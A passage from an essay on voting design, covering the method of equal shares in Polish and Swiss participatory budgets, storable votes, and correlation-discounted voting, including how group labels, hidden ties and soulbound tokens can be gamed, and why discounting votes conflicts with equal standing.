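The method also works when people's choices overlap. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten voters split $1 million equally. Six of them support the most popular project and pay $50,000 each for it. Five of those six also want a $400,000 project, but they have only $250,000 left between them, so the method funds cheaper projects that other people support. Every voter gets at least one project they approved, whereas counting votes would leave three with none.

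The method spends only $710,000 in this example because none of the remaining projects has supporters with enough virtual money to fund it. In real city votes, it uses 45% of the budget on average. Cities therefore usually raise everyone's virtual money in small steps and rerun the method until the winning projects would exceed the actual budget, then keep the last result that fits. In Lackner and Skowron's example, each voter starts with 3% of the virtual money needed to elect a candidate. The 33 supporters of d together have 99% of that amount, which is too little to elect anyone. Raising each voter's share to 1/33 of the amount needed elects a, b and d.

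### City budgets in Poland and Switzerland

In *participatory budgeting*, residents propose and vote on projects for a city to fund. In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first place to use equal shares for this. Aarau in Switzerland and Świecie in Poland followed later that year. The table combines voting figures from the cities' reports and the method's website with recounts in Pournaras (2025).

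| | Wieliczka | Aarau | Świecie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,586 | About 1,700 | 2,553 |
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 Swiss francs | 1,070,000 złoty |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Winners under equal shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Winners under vote counting | 23 | 7 | 9 |

The share of voters who got nothing is more informative than the number of winning projects, since a city can always fund more projects by choosing cheaper ones. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) found that 18% of Wieliczka's voters got none of the projects they had chosen, compared with 28% if the town had simply counted votes. Counting votes would also have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. The team included Peters and Skowron, and its comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule.

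Some popular projects lost in Wieliczka. Supporters of a 100,000-złoty nature trail started with about 157,000 złoty of virtual money, but they spent 62,700 of it on six projects that were more popular than the trail, which left them just short of the trail's price. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found in data from other cities that equal shares often drops one or more of the four most popular projects that vote counting would fund.

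About half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, which made it hard for the method to fund something they supported. Świecie therefore required voters to choose at least three, according to *Świecie 2023*. It also excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule removed one project, which 14.7% of voters supported but which would have used 48.2% of the budget.

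In Aarau, each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the winners came from every district, while the standard count would have chosen only citywide and central-district projects. But turnout was about a third of the city's target of 5,000, and around a fifth of the voters lived elsewhere. The method was also hard to explain, according to the city's final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025). Survey respondents still leaned towards using it again, averaging 6.5 on a ten-point scale. By the end of 2024, residents had completed nine of the 17 winning projects and abandoned three.

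Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have since used the method too. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recounted 35 votes held in the city and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness it examined, though total satisfaction was slightly lower.

### When a small group's share blocks a large project

That drawback can be much larger in a single district. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues describe a 2020 vote in Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, with two projects on the ballot. A $310,000 sports facility that would have used the whole budget had 403 supporters, and a $6,000 plant sculpture had 11. Under equal shares, the sculpture's supporters have about $8,200 between them, which is enough to buy it. The facility's supporters have about $301,800, slightly too little, so the sculpture wins and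 97% of voters get nothing they voted for.

EJR itself causes this problem, because any rule that satisfies it must fund the sculpture. One remedy is to compare the result with that of vote counting and choose the one that more voters prefer, judging by their ballots. Wieliczka and Świecie both included a comparison step. This would get the sports facility funded, but in the town with three groups it could remove the minority's protection altogether. The 60 members of A would prefer ten of their own projects to six, and they would outvote everyone else.

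Papasotiropoulos and colleagues instead propose letting supporters overspend their shares within limits. Their version loses the full EJR guarantee, but in tests on real city votes it left fewer people with nothing than the original method did.

### Storable votes

A legislature or committee that makes a series of decisions can give each member a stock of votes. Under *storable votes*, a system devised by the economist Alessandra Casella, members can save votes by casting fewer on some decisions, then cast several on another. The side with more votes wins each decision. Unlike in quadratic voting, a second vote on the same issue uses no more of the stock than the first.

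Suppose the town has ten yes-or-no decisions to make, everyone has ten votes, and C disagrees with A and B every time. If the 90 members of A and B each cast one vote on every decision, C's ten members can put all their votes on one decision and win it 100 to 90. This is the kind of turn-taking that Guinier wanted for permanent minorities, and C's one win in ten matches its share of the population. But A and B could defeat C on that decision if they knew which one it was and cared enough to save a few votes for it.

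C therefore can win but is not guaranteed to. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, conclude that a minority wins only when it cares a lot about an issue and the majority cares little, so the total benefit to everyone falls only slightly or even rises. In their laboratory experiments, both how often minorities won and the participants' payoffs matched the theory.

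The best strategy is hard to calculate, and participants in an earlier experiment did not play it (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*). But they did cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, and this was enough to bring the total benefit close to the theoretical prediction.

In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) studied a simpler version, a single extra "bonus vote", during student elections at Columbia University. They asked voters how important each contest was to them and where they would cast the bonus vote, and used the answers to simulate many elections. When the minority's preferences were especially strong, it won at least one contest with a probability of 15–30%. When it won, total welfare rose with a probability of 85–95%. These results suggest that a bonus vote does little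 harm but gives minorities only modest power. The bonus votes were hypothetical, so voters had no reason to choose strategically.

### Proportional shares or agreement across groups

Equal shares gives a group influence in proportion to its size and lets the group use that influence without outside support. Storable votes do something similar, though less reliably. Plural rules instead reward support from different groups, and some, such as CO-QF, give nothing to a project that only one group wants.

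Suppose residents of the town can also vote for proposal Y, which costs $10,000 like the other projects. Y has the same supporters as before (31 in A, 16 in B and 6 in C), who also approve all of their own group's projects.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Counting votes | Ten of A's projects |
| Equal shares | Six of A's projects, three of B's and one of C's |
| Adding the square roots of each group's approvals | Y and nine of A's projects |
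| Polis score | Y and nine of A's projects |
| Average group approval | Y, then a tie between all the other projects |
| CO-QF | A subsidy for Y only |

Equal shares does not fund Y, although most people in every group want it. A's projects have 60 supporters each and Y has 53, so A's members first spend all their money on their own projects. B's members then do the same. The six supporters of Y who still have money are all in C, and they have only $6,000 in total. How support is spread across groups does not affect the result, so Y would be funded first if it had 61 supporters, even if all but one of them came from A.

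But two of the plural rules would fund Y and then give all the remaining money to A. Discounting A's votes lowers its projects' scores but doesn't limit how many can win. A city that wants both common projects and a fair share for each minority would therefore do better to set aside part of the budget for each purpose.

### One decision that nobody can divide

Proportional shares cannot settle a single yes-or-no question. If k is 1, a group must include all n voters to be cohesive, so EJR gives minorities no guarantee. Suppose the town votes once on whether to make A's language the only one in its schools. A supports the change, while B and C oppose it. A has 60% of the votes, but the outcome cannot be divided in proportion to them. A lottery could give B and C a 40% chance of winning, though few people would want to decide their children's schooling by chance.

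Storable votes help only if B and C can save votes on other decisions, and winning a few decisions about parks may not make up for losing a school. A plural rule that averages approval rates across groups would defeat the change. But if B sided with A, C would still need a veto or a legal right to stop it.

### Needs that nobody else shares

Rules that reward cross-group support work badly for a minority with needs that no other group shares. Suppose C's street lacks a water main, and building one would cost $10,000. Nobody else would benefit, so nobody else votes for it. The main gets no subsidy under CO-QF, and its Polis score is about 0.0005, compared with 0.003 for each of A's projects. C's members could look for supporters in other groups, but finding them wouldn't make the main any more useful to C. Under equal shares, C's members have exactly enough money to pay for the main, whatever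 the other 90 residents think.

This protection depends on what else C's members approve. If they also approve all ten of A's projects, each of those has 70 supporters, who can afford seven of them at $143 per person per project. C's members then have nothing left for the water main. They still count as well represented under EJR because they approve seven winners, even if they would have given up all seven for running water. They can get the main by approving nothing else, and they would still enjoy the six projects that A pays for. The method therefore gives people a reason to hide their support for projects that are likely to win anyway.

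A points ballot like Aarau's reduces this problem. Suppose each member of C gives eight of their ten points to the main and one point to each of two A projects, while each member of A gives one point to each of A's ten projects. The main then costs $125 per point, compared with at least $143 for A's projects, so it wins first.

A group's proportional share may still be too small to pay for what it needs. If the water main costs $30,000, C's $10,000 cannot cover it, however its members vote. They would have to persuade others to contribute, or establish that the town owes every street running water regardless of how many people live there.

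## Who decides which groups count

The method of equal shares needs only ballots, but a group veto, a discounted vote or an average of group approval rates also needs a group structure. Whoever supplies that structure can sometimes decide the result.

In the town with three groups, proposal Y beats X by 12.0 to 7.75 under the discounted vote, which adds up the square roots of each group's support. Suppose the town clerk instead records group A as twelve neighbourhoods of five people, with Y's 31 supporters in A spread among them as evenly as possible. X's score rises to 12 × √5, or about 26.8, and Y's rises to 25.6, so X wins even though no one has moved or changed their vote.

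The clerk's decision also changes the result under other rules that use a list of groups:

| Rule | A as one group | A as twelve groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted vote | Y wins, 12.0 to 7.75 | X wins, 26.8 to 25.6 |
| One vote per group | Y wins, 3 to 1 | X wins, 12 to 9 |
| Average group approval | Y wins, 55% to 33% | X wins, 86% to 52% |
| A veto for every group | Y passes and X fails | Both fail |

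Y fails under the veto because only two of the five residents support it in five of the new neighbourhoods.

### Splitting and merging groups

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a good voting rule should be *independent of clones*, meaning that adding a near-copy of a candidate, which every voter ranks next to the original, should not help or hurt the other candidates. First-past-the-post fails this test because two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and both lose. Under the discounted vote, the clones are groups, and splitting a group into near-copies helps its members.

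If a rule only adds up group scores, any discount on large groups also rewards splitting them. Suppose a unanimous group of n people adds f(n) to a proposal's score. If splitting a group never changed the total, 60 people would add the same amount as one group or as 60 groups of one, so f(60) = 60 × f(1). The same would be true for groups of every size, so the rule would just count people, with no discount for large groups.

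People who draw electoral districts face a similar temptation. They can *pack* opponents into a few districts, where most of their votes are wasted, or *crack* them across many districts, where they narrowly lose. If the clerk knows how people will vote, dividing A into three groups is enough. One group contains all 31 supporters of Y, and the other two contain 15 and 14 of the remaining residents. X then wins 13.2 to 12.0, because its supporters in A now come from three groups while Y's still come from one.

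Since the 1960s, US courts have limited such manipulation by requiring districts to have roughly equal populations. Nobody can impose that requirement on churches or circles of friends. It doesn't apply to the US Senate either. In 1889 Congress admitted Dakota Territory as two states, which gave its people four senators instead of two.

Merging groups has the opposite effect. If the clerk lists B and C as one group, they lose to A even when they all vote together, just as they did under eigenvoting. Whether Methodists and Baptists are one group or two may depend on whether the vote concerns school prayer or the use of a particular chapel. Organisers can at least decide on the groups before they know the proposals, and recalculate the result with other plausible groupings to see whether Y still wins.

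### Four sources of labels

Legislatures and courts control legal categories, such as place of residence. These can cover everyone and are often hard to fake, but they miss friendships and most other informal ties, and official recognition may harden the divisions it records. The main chance to game them comes when officials choose the categories. Miller and colleagues suggest that a town using CO-QF could group people by neighbourhood or tax bracket. With tax brackets, the discounted vote would favour the rich if there were few of them. If group C contained the ten richest residents, each would add an average of 0.32 to a proposal they all supported, compared with 0.13 for each member of a unanimous group A. Prussia's much more extreme system, used from 1849 to 1918, divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and chose a third of the electors. At first, the top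 class contained about 5% of voters and the bottom class more than 80%.

Participants have control when they declare their own affiliations, as in Lexicon's voting tool. They can include ties that no official knows about and refuse labels they don't accept, but they can also hide ties or invent them. Organisers then have to decide what to do with people who declare nothing. Counting each of them as a separate group rewards people for not declaring their ties, while putting them all in one group treats unconnected people as if they were allied.

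Employers, universities and churches can confirm who belongs to them. Their records are harder to fake than a personal statement, but relying on them gives these institutions some power over their members' votes. Organizations that issue records can also be corrupt. Ohlhaver and colleagues, for example, imagine conferences that sell false proof of attendance. Third-party records also miss informal ties and may cover only a small share of participants, as Gitcoin found.

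Software can instead infer groups from people's behaviour. Its designers decide which behaviour matters, and they have little data on newcomers. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin predicts that if a voting system measured correlation from Twitter posts, people would write posts that made them look independent, and might use bots. He prefers to infer ties from the votes themselves. In his proposal, each *pair* of voters shares one vote, which is split among the issues on which they agree.

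Buterin gives an example in which three allies vote yes on an issue and two people vote no. The two opponents agree on nothing else, so their pair contributes a whole vote to the no side. The allies agree on many other issues, so their three pairs contribute only 11/12 of a vote (¼ + ⅓ + ⅓) to the yes side, which loses. But if the allies could abstain on everything else, each of their pairs would contribute a whole vote and the yes side would win 3 to 1. They would lose little by abstaining if they cared about only one issue. Buterin acknowledges that the pairwise method isn't ideal and that finding a better one is an open research problem.

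### What people gain by hiding their ties

Suppose the town relies on self-declaration and counts anyone who declares nothing as a group of one. If all 60 members of A support X and declare their membership, the last of them adds only 0.06 to X's score. That person would add 1, about fifteen times as much, by leaving the form blank. Leaving it blank helps X as long as at least one other supporter still declares membership of A. If everyone leaves it blank, the discount disappears and X wins 60 to 53, as under plain QV.

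Voters can also change the result by lying about which group they belong to. Twenty-nine of A's members approve X but not Y. If seven of them claimed to belong to B and another seven to C, X would win by 12.07 to 12.02.

Two people who trade votes also have a reason to hide their tie. In the example from *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, two voters split their credits equally between their favourite projects, and each project gets 14 votes instead of 10. If the organisers know about the tie and treat the pair as one group, each project gets √(50 + 50) = 10 votes, so the voters gain nothing by trading.

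People may also change which groups they actually belong to. Some might join a club in another part of town to make their support look broader. This could be good if they make friends there, but a membership list doesn't show whether they ever attend. Others might avoid a trade union because membership would reduce the weight of their votes. That would especially harm poor or persecuted people, who often depend on their organisations for protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to reveal its members' names, partly because exposure could discourage people from joining. A compulsory register of groups would create a similar risk, and the discount would give people another reason not to join.

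Ohlhaver and colleagues thought it would be naive to expect these incentives to cancel out. People would want proof of membership in communities where they hoped to have influence, and would avoid it in communities they cared about less. But a community could, for example, give its members private credentials for its own votes, then encourage them to keep the credentials secret in wider votes.

They suggest several remedies. A state could require every voter to show which county and municipality they live in. People at a conference could confirm one another's attendance, so that a cheat would have to bribe many people. Mutual confirmation works better against invented ties than hidden ones, because two friends who would both be given less weight if their tie were known have the same reason to keep quiet. Organisers could also reward whistleblowers, though someone might frame a group by offering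 bribes in its name.

If declaring a social tie lowers someone's weight and nobody can detect an omission, a person who wants influence has no reason to declare it. To encourage truthful reporting, a system needs some chance of detecting omissions or a benefit from membership that outweighs this discount. In 2025, Miller and colleagues left incentives for truthful reporting to future work, and nobody in their simulations could lie about their groups. They also proposed studying how groups form, which matters if people choose their associations with the discount in mind.

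### Soulbound tokens

Ohlhaver and colleagues proposed *soulbound tokens* as a better form of third-party record. Each person has one or more accounts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Other accounts can issue tokens to a person's account. For example, a university could issue one to record a degree, or a company to record employment. The holder cannot transfer a token, though the issuer may be able to revoke it. A voting program could compare the tokens of people who support the same option and discount the votes of those who share many.

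A 2022 post on Gitcoin's forum, *How Soulbound Tokens Can Make Gitcoin Grants More Pluralistic*, offers a simple formula for the matching weight of two donors:

1 − (number of tokens they share)/(average number of tokens they hold).

If Alice and Bob each hold five relevant tokens and share two, their weight is ⅗. The post describes this as a first attempt, and it is easy to game. They could raise their weight to ⅘ by each collecting five more tokens that the other lacks, even if they were as close as before, or to 1 by hiding the two tokens they share.

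One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that donors would benefit from revealing only enough to qualify for the round. Adam Stallard, who works on the identity project BrightID, made the same objection in *Thoughts on DeSoc*. If people choose which credentials to show, he wrote, smart colluders will choose the ones that minimise their correlation. The original poster replied that software could check whether a donor had revealed every relevant token. But this check would miss unrecorded ties and any tokens the donor kept in a separate account.

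Ohlhaver and colleagues concede that the tokens could automate "red-lining" (denying services to people from disfavoured groups), help attackers find members of those groups, and help governments enforce restrictive migration policies. They respond that existing systems already discriminate, and that public tokens would make discrimination easier to see and contest. This is only partly convincing, because a landlord who rejects someone after reading their tokens doesn't have to admit it, and the public record makes such screening easier. Ohlhaver and colleagues also argue that the system only needs to be "acceptably non-dystopian" and better than the alternatives, which Molly White (2022) calls an "awfully low bar" in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*.

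White, a software engineer and critic of the cryptocurrency industry, is especially worried about tokens that people receive without their consent and can never remove. These could contain someone's home address or intimate pictures. They could also distort a vote. Suppose the town uses CO-QF's method for overlapping groups and splits each person's weight equally among their tokens. An opponent of Y sends each of its 53 supporters a token for membership of an imaginary club. Y's score falls from 12.0 to 9.9, because half of each supporter's weight now belongs to a group they all share. With 13 imaginary clubs, it falls to 7.72 and X wins. Requiring consent would stop this attack, but it would also let people refuse accurate tokens that reduced their influence. Organisers could accept tokens only from approved issuers, but this would give the organisers the power to decide which groups count.

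Cryptography can reduce how much people have to reveal. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, someone can prove a statement is true without disclosing the evidence for it. For example, a person could prove that they are an adult citizen without giving their name or date of birth. Similar methods might let a program calculate a discount from group memberships that stay hidden. But Ohlhaver and colleagues list the conflict between privacy and correlation discounts as an open question, because communities that keep their ties entirely private can escape the discount.

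Making proofs private may also encourage more people to demand them. White discusses Buterin's suggestion that people could prove they have no criminal record. The time and money such checks take now limit their use. If they were instant and cheap, any club or online game could require one, which would shut people with convictions out of much more of ordinary life. Demands for proof of employment or religion could spread in the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) that efforts to prevent abuse by those who check IDs were ongoing.

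### Many identities or one

In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin discussed systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to give each person exactly one identity. These systems can hide a person's name, but he thinks they still threaten privacy. If an application allows only one account per person, nobody can keep a second account under a pseudonym. A government or employer could also force people to reveal everything linked to their single identity. A known limit of five identities per person wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could demand to see all five.

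Buterin thinks N identities should ideally cost N² in total, so that people could afford a second or third but not a thousand. This fits the quadratic funding formula, in which N accounts that each give $1 produce N² dollars of funding. He thinks we would come close to this ideal if governments, companies and communities all issued identities and none of them had nearly the whole market.

This would help against Sybil attacks, but it wouldn't solve the problem of group labels. Buterin himself writes that voting systems need some indication of whether support comes from one actor or many less coordinated people. Making extra identities harder to obtain discourages one person from posing as a hundred, but it doesn't show whether a hundred real people work for the same company. It may even make this harder to discover, because someone can link their employer to one account and vote with another.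 IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, a design published on an Ethereum website, presents this separation as an advantage. A person might have one identity for voting, another for business and a third for pseudonymous posts.

The book *Plurality* proposes avoiding central surveillance by relying on people and institutions that already know the relevant facts. A passage that Buterin quotes from its chapter *Identity and Personhood* gives the example of someone's age, which old friends, a school or a doctor could all vouch for. This works well for a single fact, but a correlation discount has to combine many facts, and the combination reveals more than any one of them. A priest knows who attends church and a manager knows who works at the firm, but neither needs to know both.

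### Telling people their votes count for less

Even with a complete and accurate list, organisers would have to justify the discount to the people it affects. Suppose a member of A asks why her support added only 0.06 to X's score. The organisers would have to answer that 59 other members of her church also supported X. But she may have made up her mind alone, and the outcome will affect her as much as anyone else.

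The strongest objection is that an equal vote recognises each citizen's equal standing, and people should not lose part of their vote by exercising their freedom to worship or make friends. Buterin writes that correlation discounts would correct for what people online call "NPCs", after the background characters in computer games. He describes them as a mass of people who "might as well just be one person" because they have the same beliefs and sources of information. This may sometimes be accurate when describing evidence, but it is an insulting way to describe citizens, because a law can make the life of each person better or worse even when sixty people agree.

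The discount would also be larger for some people than for others. A recent immigrant may live, work and worship with the same people, while someone with colleagues in one city, friends in another and an unusual hobby shares few groups with any one person. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that immigrants and adolescents could start with tokens that pool them with their families or local communities, and gain influence in wider networks as their affiliations diversify. They present this as a more gradual alternative to arbitrary age and residence limits. But if this system replaced an equal vote, people would need varied social ties before they had a full say.

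Defenders of these rules often reply that electoral systems already weight votes by group. Buterin's main example is the US Senate, where California and Wyoming each have two senators although California has almost 70 times as many people. Even where districts have equal populations, a vote is more likely to affect the result in a close district than in a safe one. They argue that since some grouping is unavoidable, it is better to choose one deliberately.

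This reply shows that no large electoral system gives everyone exactly the same influence, but it doesn't justify further inequality. Many people think the Senate is unfair because it gives voters unequal influence. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court refused to let states use the Senate as a model for their legislatures and required districts with roughly equal populations.

Territory and social ties also differ in important ways. Every voter in California gets the same representation in the Senate, regardless of their beliefs or friends. Under the discounted vote, a person's weight depends on how many members of her group support the same option, so she may not know it until the votes are in. Religion also has special legal protection in many countries, because governments have often used it to deny people equal treatment. Even if a government used the same formula to discount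 votes within every faith, members of the largest one would lose the most weight per person. Using neighbourhoods instead doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since they can closely match religion or race.

Ohlhaver and colleagues cite two informal Twitter polls by Buterin as evidence that people find it intuitive to take diversity into account. The polls are weak support for a public voting rule, because his followers are not a typical electorate and people who approve of diversity in general may not accept a smaller vote for themselves.

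A discount is much easier to defend when nobody has a right to equal influence. A foundation can choose to reward broad support with its own money, and donors whose gifts attract no subsidy still help the projects they chose. It can also reasonably subsidize donations less when they come from employees of the company behind the project. Many councils similarly bar members from voting on contracts that would benefit their employers, but that rule covers a specific interest in a specific decision, and it applies to officials who use power on other people's behalf. Citizens in a referendum are entitled to vote for their own interests, and sharing a faith or a circle of friends is not a conflict of interest. A government that wants to know how widely a proposal is supported across groups could count every vote equally and use a separate, voluntary survey to estimate each group's support.
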